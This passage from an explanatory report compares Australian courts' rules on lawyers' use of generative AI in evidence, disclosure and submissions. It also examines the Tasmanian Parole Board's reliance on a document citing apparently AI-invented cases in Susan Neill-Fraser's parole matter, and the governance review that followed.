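| Federal Court of Australia | Nothing whose entry would breach a duty attached to the information | Allowed if the document reflects the witness's own recollection, knowledge or experience | Compulsory for some uses in evidence; otherwise when the court requires it | Costs; questions about professional duties |
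| Administrative Review Tribunal | Nothing whose entry would breach a duty attached to the information | Allowed, but AI must not make up, exaggerate, change or add to evidence | Compulsory for some uses in evidence, including translation; otherwise when required | Correction or withdrawal, less or no weight; referral for lawyers |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | No sensitive information in public tools | Evidence must be authentic, and AI must not alter it misleadingly | Users explain their use if required | Disregarding material, costs or other orders, referral |
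| Supreme Court of Victoria | No confidential or sensitive information in public tools; closed tools after checking the terms | Particular caution; the witness's own knowledge and words | When the court directs; users must be able to identify the AI-written parts | Costs; personal costs and referral for lawyers |
| Supreme Court of Western Australia | No confidential, suppressed or privileged information in public or unsecured tools | Caution; the witness's own words | When the court directs, or where otherwise necessary or appropriate | No list of penalties; whoever signs or files the document answers for it |
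| Supreme Court of NSW | Suppressed or compelled material only in a controlled environment | AI must not generate affidavits or witness statements | Affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content | The court's general powers over costs, contempt and referral |

South Australia and Queensland don't fit this grid. The South Australian Courts' announcement describes their guidelines as comprehensive, with examples of proper and improper use, but doesn't give a rule on each of the four points. Lawyers filing in Adelaide therefore need to read the full text. They also need to check whether the court rules now give the guidelines force, because ignoring a guideline could then breach the rules. Litigants without lawyers get a separate information sheet that explains the Harman undertaking in plain language, according to the Law Society of South Australia's *Advocacy Notes* (2026).

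Queensland's Practice Direction 5 of 2025 covers only the accuracy of references in submissions. The Queensland Law Society supports it as "technology-neutral", meaning that an invented case breaches the direction whether a chatbot or a person produced it. Existing duties govern what lawyers enter into AI tools and how they prepare affidavits. Queensland also has a direction on expert evidence in criminal cases, and its guidelines for non-lawyers don't require disclosure, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission.

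### Where the rules agree and where they conflict

The courts largely agree on what to keep out of public tools, and their approaches to closed tools differ mostly in emphasis. In Victoria, users must satisfy themselves from the contract or the settings that the information will stay in a secure environment. The Federal Court also warns that even a closed tool may lead to a breach of the implied undertaking if someone later uses its output for another purpose. It concedes that being certain about such limits may be "inconvenient or even quite difficult", and suggests that this may be a reason not to use the tool.

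Australian courts' AI rules do conflict on evidence. Kyrou (2026), a Federal Court judge and President of the Administrative Review Tribunal, contrasted the New South Wales note, SC Gen 23, with the Federal Court's "less prescriptive" approach. Under SC Gen 23, AI must not generate the content of affidavits, witness statements, character references or other material tendered in evidence. Every affidavit must state that nobody used AI to generate its content, or to alter, strengthen, dilute or even rephrase what the witness said.

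The ban does not cover preparatory work, and Mondaq lists chronologies, indexes, witness lists and document summaries among the permitted uses. The Commission adds that the court may allow other uses in exceptional cases. The state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal, which hears tenancy and consumer disputes among others, has a modified version of these rules that still restricts AI in statutory declarations and witness statements, according to the Tenants' Union of NSW's *NCAT's procedural direction about Generative AI* (2026).

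No court has the strictest rules on every point, so a lawyer can't follow one court's rules everywhere. For example, New South Wales exempts translation tools from its restrictions, but the Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears many migration cases, requires disclosure whenever AI has translated a witness statement. The disclosure should name the tool and state whether someone competent in both languages checked the result, whether anyone changed the translation afterwards, and whether the original is available.

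Expert reports need the most planning, because some obligations arise before the expert writes anything. In New South Wales, an expert needs the court's permission before using AI to draft a report, so an engineer who drafted one with AI for a Hobart case may be unable to reuse it in Sydney. In the Federal Circuit and Family Court, the lawyer must give a private expert the practice direction and make sure the expert certifies having read it. The tribunal's separate direction on expert evidence, which Kyrou quotes, requires the report to state whether it includes AI content. If so, the expert must identify the content and the tool, and certify that they have personally checked all of that content.

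The disclosure rules also differ in detail. The Federal Court wants a concise statement at the start of a witness's or expert's document, showing where and how someone used AI. The tribunal also wants the name of the tool and an account of the checking, but accepts a sentence or two. It exempts incidental results of ordinary research, such as the AI summary at the top of a search page, if the person doesn't materially rely on them. This exemption sensibly addresses the fear that lawyers will have to disclose every AI feature in their everyday software.

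Submissions cause less trouble. In Sydney, the author must verify in the body of an AI-assisted submission that its citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. In Melbourne, the practice note rules out using one AI tool to confirm what another produced. The tribunal's wording is looser, barring people only from relying solely on a tool to verify that tool's own output. But it also defines verification as an independent check against the relevant source material, so a lawyer who just asks another chatbot will probably not comply there either.

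The tribunal will usually consider referring a representative to a regulator only after deciding the case, so that their conduct does not count against the client. Other courts could usefully copy this practice.

### The closest match to Tasmania's guidelines

Tasmania's guidelines most resemble the Federal Court's practice note. The three areas where Tasmania treats AI as riskier, from pleadings to confidential information, match three headings in the note almost word for word. The note also has close counterparts to Tasmania's expectations about basic understanding, due care, existing duties and explaining AI use, and both documents cover witnesses and third parties.

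The Federal Court requires disclosure of some uses of AI in evidence, while ordinary witnesses in Tasmania must disclose AI use only if asked. Tasmania also lists more consequences than the Federal Court does. Its warning to lawyers about personal costs orders and referral is closer to Victoria's, and its power to give a document less weight also appears in the tribunal's direction.

Carolino does not identify a model for the Tasmanian text, so the resemblance does not prove that the judges borrowed from the Federal Court. Judges who face the same problem and read the same cases may well choose similar wording. The Administrative Review Tribunal, by contrast, acknowledges that it adapted its direction, with the Chief Justice's permission, from the Federal Court's note.

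For Tasmanian lawyers, the Federal Court's published note is a useful companion to the local guidelines. It lists what the person responsible for a document should have confirmed, including that the facts pleaded can reasonably be proved, that the evidence cited exists and that chronologies are accurate. A document that meets these requirements is unlikely to fall short of what a judge in Hobart expects.

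### One affidavit in three courts

Suppose a Hobart solicitor acts for a food wholesaler that is suing a trucking company over late deliveries. Depending on the parties and the claims, the case might belong in the Supreme Court of Tasmania, the Supreme Court of New South Wales or the Federal Court, and a judge may later transfer it between them. The main witness is the wholesaler's operations manager.

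The solicitor records an interview with the manager and uses the firm's closed AI tool to transcribe it. From 600 delivery dockets, the tool also produces a schedule of 61 late deliveries, which the manager attaches to her affidavit and relies on in paragraph 12. Finally, the tool rewords paragraph 15, changing "he rings me and goes, the trucks have been behind all month" to "he telephoned me and said that the trucks had been behind schedule all month".

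In Hobart, the solicitor can probably file this affidavit without mentioning AI. She has to check the schedule against the dockets, and the manager has to confirm that paragraph 15 matches her own memory. The solicitor must also be ready to explain the tool, the three jobs and the checks if the judge asks.

In the Federal Court, the same affidavit needs a disclosure at the start, because AI analysed information that the witness relies on to state a fact. One sentence would be enough: "A generative AI tool prepared the schedule in paragraph 12 from 600 delivery dockets, and I have checked it against them." It is less clear whether the changes to paragraph 15 need disclosing. A change of grammar rarely affects whether or how a court can use the evidence, so it rarely needs to be disclosed. But if the parties dispute the caller's exact words, the solicitor should disclose the rewriting or, preferably,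 restore the original wording.

In Sydney, the affidavit can't be used as it stands. The tool rephrased the manager's evidence, so she can't truthfully make the required statement about AI. Leaving the statement out would breach the practice note, and swearing it knowing it was false could be a criminal offence. The solicitor has to redraft paragraph 15 from the recording without AI. The transcript can stay because SC Gen 23 exempts transcription tools, but the schedule has to come out because the manager would be tendering AI-generated material in evidence. The solicitor may still use the schedule privately as a guide to the dockets, but a person should prepare the version that goes to the court.

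Preparing that version by hand takes less time than it seems. At 30 seconds a docket, reading all 600 takes five hours. Checking only the 61 entries in the AI schedule would take about half an hour, but would not reveal any late deliveries the tool had missed. Even in Hobart, somebody has to read all 600 dockets to verify the total properly. A solicitor who doesn't yet know where the case will end up should therefore draft the affidavit for Sydney from the start.

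### National rules or local ones

In August 2026, *'Lack of uniformity'* (Neilson, 2026) reported on a speech Kyrou had given in Canada in June. Its headline referred to the courts' "AI consistency problem", but Kyrou used the phrase "lack of uniformity" to describe differences in how much judges and tribunal members understand about AI and how much it concerns them. Elsewhere in the speech, he said that Australia has "no uniform national approach" to AI in its courts. He attributed this to the lack of any body that governs all the courts, but did not call for one set of rules.

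The Supreme Court of Victoria told the Law Reform Commission that the legal profession is national and that practitioners should not have to change their approach to AI from court to court where this is avoidable. Victoria's prosecutors were worried about expert reports, which are used in successive courts as a case moves between them. The UNSW centre warned that a tool might be acceptable in one court and not in another. The Law Society of Western Australia thinks the differences make it harder for lawyers to meet their obligations. The burden probably falls most heavily on small firms, which include most firms in Tasmania, because a sole practitioner has to learn the same rules as a firm with 500 lawyers and a compliance department.

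The case for local rules rests partly on differences in workload. Representatives of the Magistrates' Court of Victoria told the Commission that their court handles so many cases that any extra step has a magnified effect. A declaration that is trivial in a two-week commercial trial could be a nuisance in a list of 80 short hearings.

A more serious obstacle is that lawyers disagree about what a national rule should contain. The Law Council of Australia supported a Federal Court practice note in principle, but had no settled position on its contents because its member bodies had mixed views. South Australia's Law Society wanted mandatory disclosure and limits on AI in evidence, much as in New South Wales, while Western Australia's opposed both. Anyone drafting a national rule now would have to choose between these positions or write something so vague that each court kept its current approach.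 A uniform rule could also be slower to amend, since every court would have to agree to each change.

National rules seem worth having for evidence, since work that complies with one court's rules can currently be unusable in another. They matter much less for submissions, because every court expects real authorities that support the point.

The courts can already agree on such a text through the Council of Chief Justices, which produced the expert witness code that Tasmania brought in within three months. In March 2026 the Council also published a common position on judges' own use of AI, which bars them from using generative AI to decide cases. The Commission recommended that Victoria's Chief Justice consider working through the Council towards a consistent national response. The New South Wales review may do more in the short term, because most of the conflict over affidavits would disappear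 if that court replaced its ban with compulsory disclosure, as in the Federal Court.

### Whether lawyers read the rules

Even uniform rules do little for lawyers who have not read them. The Commission cites a 2025 census of Victorian lawyers by the Victorian Legal Services Board + Commissioner, in which only 29.1 per cent of respondents had read the state's 2024 court guidelines. The Commission does not say how many lawyers responded or how the regulator recruited them, so it is hard to judge how well they represent the profession.

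The result looks worse than it is, because many lawyers never go to court. If half of the respondents did only conveyancing, wills or in-house work, and none of them had read the guidelines, then about 58 per cent of the others had. Even then, roughly two in five court lawyers would not have read the guidelines about a year after they were published.

The same census found that 96 per cent of lawyers agreed they had a duty to make sure their use of AI met their professional obligations. So lawyers needed the guidelines for details, such as how to check a citation or when to disclose AI use, but most had not read those details. About 80 per cent saw insufficient guidance as a risk of using AI, though some of them presumably had not read the existing guidance.

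The Commission thought that turning the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines into a practice note might make more lawyers aware of them, and the court has since done so. Tasmania's legal profession is small, so lawyers there may learn of its guidelines faster than Victorian lawyers learned of theirs, but nobody has published figures on this.

Lawyers are more likely to learn of an AI rule if it requires a statement in the documents they file. A Sydney solicitor may never read SC Gen 23, but if she leaves the statement about AI out of an affidavit, her opponent or the judge can see that it is missing. Nothing in a Tasmanian affidavit provides a similar reminder, so a lawyer who has not read the guidelines may first learn of them when a judge asks which tool she used.

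## The Parole Board's invented cases and the reach of the guidelines

Tasmania's best-known example of invented cases arose at the Parole Board of Tasmania, which court rules on AI do not cover. The Board decides which prisoners can serve the rest of their sentence in the community, and on what conditions. It barred a woman on parole from publicly claiming she was innocent, relying partly on a document that cited nonexistent cases. The Supreme Court declared the restriction invalid on 15 September 2026, five weeks before the guidelines appeared.

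The woman is Susan Neill-Fraser. In 2010 a jury convicted her of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, who had disappeared from their yacht off Hobart on Australia Day 2009. She has always denied it, but all her appeals have failed. The parole case concerned only what she could say about her conviction.

### Two conditions and a slow challenge

Neill-Fraser left prison on parole in October 2022, after serving 13 years of a 23-year sentence. In late 2024 she spoke with the director of Griffith University's Innocence Project and asked her parole officer whether she could discuss her case, according to Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser’s Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026), a blog post based on press reports. In December the board added a condition barring her from claiming to any media outlet, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent or wrongly convicted.

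The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal organisation in Melbourne, challenged the condition in the Supreme Court in April 2025. According to Pulse Tasmania's *Parole board lifts media gag order on convicted murderer Susan Neill-Fraser*, the centre argued that the condition was unreasonable, improper and contrary to the freedom of political communication that the High Court has found implied in the Australian Constitution.

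In May the board replaced the condition with a broader one. SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026), another blog post that draws on the press, quotes the new condition, which covered third parties, written statements, social media and podcasts. Neill-Fraser could not "dispute the legitimacy of your conviction or sentencing". The board wanted to spare Chappell's family further distress, a serious concern because the family has lived with a public campaign against the verdict for well over a decade.

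Neill-Fraser risked another seven years in prison if she broke the condition, according to SmarterArticles. According to the same post, time on parole does not count towards a Tasmanian sentence if the board revokes parole. The true figure may therefore be closer to ten years.

At a hearing in August 2025, her lawyer complained that the challenge was "getting a bit long in the tooth", AAP's *Political hiatus keeps media gag on killer granny* reported. A year later, her lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases cited in a "rationale document" that an official had prepared for the board. Nobody has reported when they first received the document, so they may have taken months or only days to notice the false cases.

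The board withdrew the condition on 25 August 2026, about 20 months after it first restricted what she could say. The case continued because the withdrawal did not settle whether the restriction had been lawful or stop the board from imposing it again. On 15 September the state conceded that both versions were invalid, and Justice Stephen Estcourt made the declaration. The concession left him little to decide. He had dissented in 2021, when the appeal court upheld her conviction two to one.

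### The legal grounds and the role of AI

The judge's reasons were that the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness and that the condition was legally unreasonable and uncertain, according to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026). Tasmania's Judicial Review Act 2000 lists all three among the grounds for challenging an official decision.

Procedural fairness required the board to tell her what it was considering and to hear her before it decided. The condition was uncertain because she could not tell what it allowed. Read literally, it might have prevented her from having a lawyer announce a new appeal. Legal unreasonableness is harder to prove, because the decision usually has to lack any intelligible justification. It is not enough that the judge would have decided differently.

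The invented cases were therefore one fact among several, not a separate ground of invalidity. They bear most directly on unreasonableness, since the board relied on them for part of its justification. The conditions would still have been invalid if the cases had been real, because the board failed to hear her and the wording was unclear.

Neill-Fraser's case is a weak precedent on whether the invented cases would have been enough on their own, because the state's concession meant that nobody tested the question. In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024), the High Court asked whether a decision could realistically have been different without the error. The state could have argued that the invented cases changed nothing, because the board's power to set conditions comes from legislation and doesn't depend on precedent. The argument that they mattered seems stronger to me. Neill-Fraser's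 lawyer told the court that the document "argued forcefully" for the condition, according to The Point, a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank, and examples of similar conditions elsewhere can make an unusual restriction look routine. The judgment also appears to leave open whether a parole board can ever lawfully stop someone from disputing a conviction in public, since the implied freedom is not among the judge's three reasons.

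The cases did not exist, and AI probably invented them. Novaknown reports that Neill-Fraser's lawyer told the court the official had used AI to prepare the document. The state accepted that the cases were "likely AI-generated hallucinations", in the Human Rights Law Centre's words. The Attorney-General, the minister responsible for the justice system, referred only to "inaccurate information". Nobody has publicly identified the tool or released the prompts.

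People can also copy a false citation from a website. But the document cited supposed examples of similar conditions elsewhere, and such conditions are so rare that a language model asked for examples has few real ones to reproduce. Novaknown fairly adds that the reports do not show that board members generated the citations themselves, or that the document was their only reason for imposing the restriction.

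### The political response and the KordaMentha review

The Attorney-General called the inaccurate information unacceptable. He promised to write to the board's chair asking for an explanation of its professional standards and an assurance that the error would not recur. He also stressed that the board is independent and that the government has no role in its decisions. Augustine mistakenly described the restriction as a court order, when in fact the board had imposed it and the court removed it.

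O'Connor, for the Greens, welcomed the request for an explanation but asked how widely the board and the Department of Justice use AI, and whether budget cuts of $68 million would make the department's staff rely on it more. No public evidence connects the cuts with the invented cases.

The board was busier in 2024–25, when it dealt with 724 matters at 31 meetings, compared with 663 at 34 meetings the year before, according to figures Novaknown takes from the board's annual report. That is about 23 matters a meeting, or some 18 minutes each if a meeting lasts seven hours. Members are unlikely to spend that time looking up citations in a staff document, which might help explain why none of them noticed the false cases, though not how the cases got there.

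The Department of Justice was also to check whether AI had informed other parole decisions, according to an ABC report of 19 September that Novaknown cites. The government then commissioned KordaMentha, an Australian advisory firm, to review the board independently. *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* (Carolino, 2026) summarises the terms of reference. The firm will examine any instance in which someone presented inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material to the board. It will also examine the roles of members and support staff, how the board analyses the information it receives, and any weakness that could make its decisions unsound. Taken literally, the first item extends beyond the Neill-Fraser case and includes a prisoner's parole application if it contains inaccurate or unreliable AI-generated material.

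KordaMentha may recommend changes to legislation, policy, procedure and training, but it may not decide whether any individual breached a duty. It must respect the board's independence and avoid prejudicing any employment or court process. Before criticising anyone, it must tell them the substance of the proposed finding and give them a reasonable chance to respond, much as the board should have done with Neill-Fraser.

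The final report will go to the Attorney-General and the head of the department. Carolino mentions no deadline and no obligation to publish it. No findings appear to have become public by early December 2026.

### Whether the guidelines would have applied

None of the guidelines' six expectations applied to the official's document. The guidelines did not exist when the official wrote it, and they concern documents for the Supreme Court's proceedings, while this one was for a decision by the board. Searching for each case would have exposed the invented ones in minutes.

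Whether the guidelines apply to a document depends on where it is going, not on who writes it. Officers of Community Corrections, part of the Department of Justice, write reports on offenders for both sentencing judges and the Parole Board. An officer who uses a chatbot to draft a report for a Supreme Court judge must verify the report and, if asked, disclose the AI use. The guidelines don't apply if the same officer uses the chatbot to write about the same offender for the board.

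The answer is less clear if a document written for the board is later used as evidence in court. Suppose the guidelines had been in force during Neill-Fraser's challenge, and a government lawyer had attached the rationale document to an affidavit to show what the board considered. The guidelines would cover the affidavit, because its author wrote it for the proceedings, but they might not cover the attachment, depending on what "produce" means. In ordinary English, to produce a document is to create it, but in litigation it often means to hand it over. Under the first meaning, the guidelines would not cover the attachment, because its author created it for the board.

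The guidelines would apply under the second meaning, but a lawyer verifying the attachment could not correct it. It is evidence of what the board had before it, and deleting the false cases would be tampering with that evidence. She should still check whether the cases exist. If they do not, she should tell the court, whichever meaning is right, because her duty not to mislead it predates the guidelines.

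A lawyer who cited the same cases in a written submission would be presenting them as law. If she had used AI to prepare the submission, she would have to verify every one. If she had copied the cases from the board's document and written the submission without AI, the verification expectation would not literally apply, because it concerns documents prepared with generative AI, but her ordinary duties of competence and honesty would still require her to check them. A self-represented litigant who trusted an official document and copied its citations would have no such professional duties, and a judge should probably treat him leniently.

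The judge could also ask how the board's document was written. The state's lawyers would have to ask its author, who would have had no reason under the guidelines to keep a record of the AI tool used or any checks made.

Invented authorities are also easier to catch in court, where an opponent reads each submission and the judge's staff look up the cases, as they did in *Dayal*. The board had no opposing party to check the document, and it made its decision without giving Neill-Fraser a fair hearing. The false cases were discovered only because she had a legal organisation supporting her and was already in court, which most people on parole could not afford.

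The five-week gap between the case and the guidelines does not by itself show that the case prompted them. The October article on the review mentions the guidelines only as other legal news. The judges must have known about the case, since one of them decided it, but they also had other reasons to act. Courts in all five other states had already issued guidance, and invented authorities were turning up in courts across the country. The guidelines would also have been an odd response to the board's error, because they would not have prevented it.

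### Rules inside public bodies

Government policies and the general law cover AI use inside Tasmania's public bodies. O'Connor refers to Tasmanian Government guidelines that recommend specific guardrails for AI. The Department of Justice also has an "AI use policy", and the Attorney-General asked the department's head to remind employees that they must comply with it, according to The Queenslander. Neither politician said what these documents require. In June 2024, the federal, state and territory governments agreed on a national framework for the use of AI in government. The framework sets out good practice but gives citizens no enforceable rights.

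It isn't clear how far the department's policy applies to the board. The annual report of the Parole Board of Tasmania (2025) gives a postal address at the department. If the board's support staff are department employees, the policy binds them, and the State Service Act 2000 requires them to act with care and diligence. Their employer would have to decide whether any of them fell short of that standard, and KordaMentha may not address the question. The board's members, however, hold statutory office, and a minister who insists on their independence can't easily direct how they use chatbots.

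Someone on parole generally cannot go to court merely because an official broke an internal policy, but she can if she was denied procedural fairness. A fair hearing would probably have been the best protection here, because it would have given the document to the person with the strongest reason to find errors in it. If the board had sent it to Neill-Fraser before imposing the first condition and given her two weeks to reply, her lawyers could have searched for the cases then. Requiring staff to verify authorities would also help, but it would leave the checking to the office that made the mistake.

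### Rules for judges

Tasmania's guidelines also do not cover judges, although a judge who relied on an invented case could do more damage than a lawyer who cited one. The Council of Chief Justices, which includes Tasmania's Chief Justice, opposes using generative AI to decide cases, but that objection does not apply to many smaller tasks, such as summarising a transcript or finding a passage in a long exhibit.

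Other states have more detailed rules. The Supreme Court of Victoria allows its judges and staff to use only court-approved AI tools for work on cases, and warns that the permitted uses do not replace reading or listening to the evidence. It also says judges should give their staff clear directions on how to use AI and how much of that use to disclose. New South Wales has separate guidelines for judges and a practice note for court users, both listed by the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession.

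Queensland Courts' *The Use of Generative AI* covers more bodies. Its listed adopters include the Supreme Court, the Magistrates Courts and the state's Civil and Administrative Tribunal, which reviews many government decisions, but no parole board.

Tasmania's judges may have an internal policy on AI, which the court would not have to publish. Publishing one would still be useful, because a litigant who found a non-existent case in a judgment would know what checks the judge should have made. Judges already have a published standard of this kind for lawyers.
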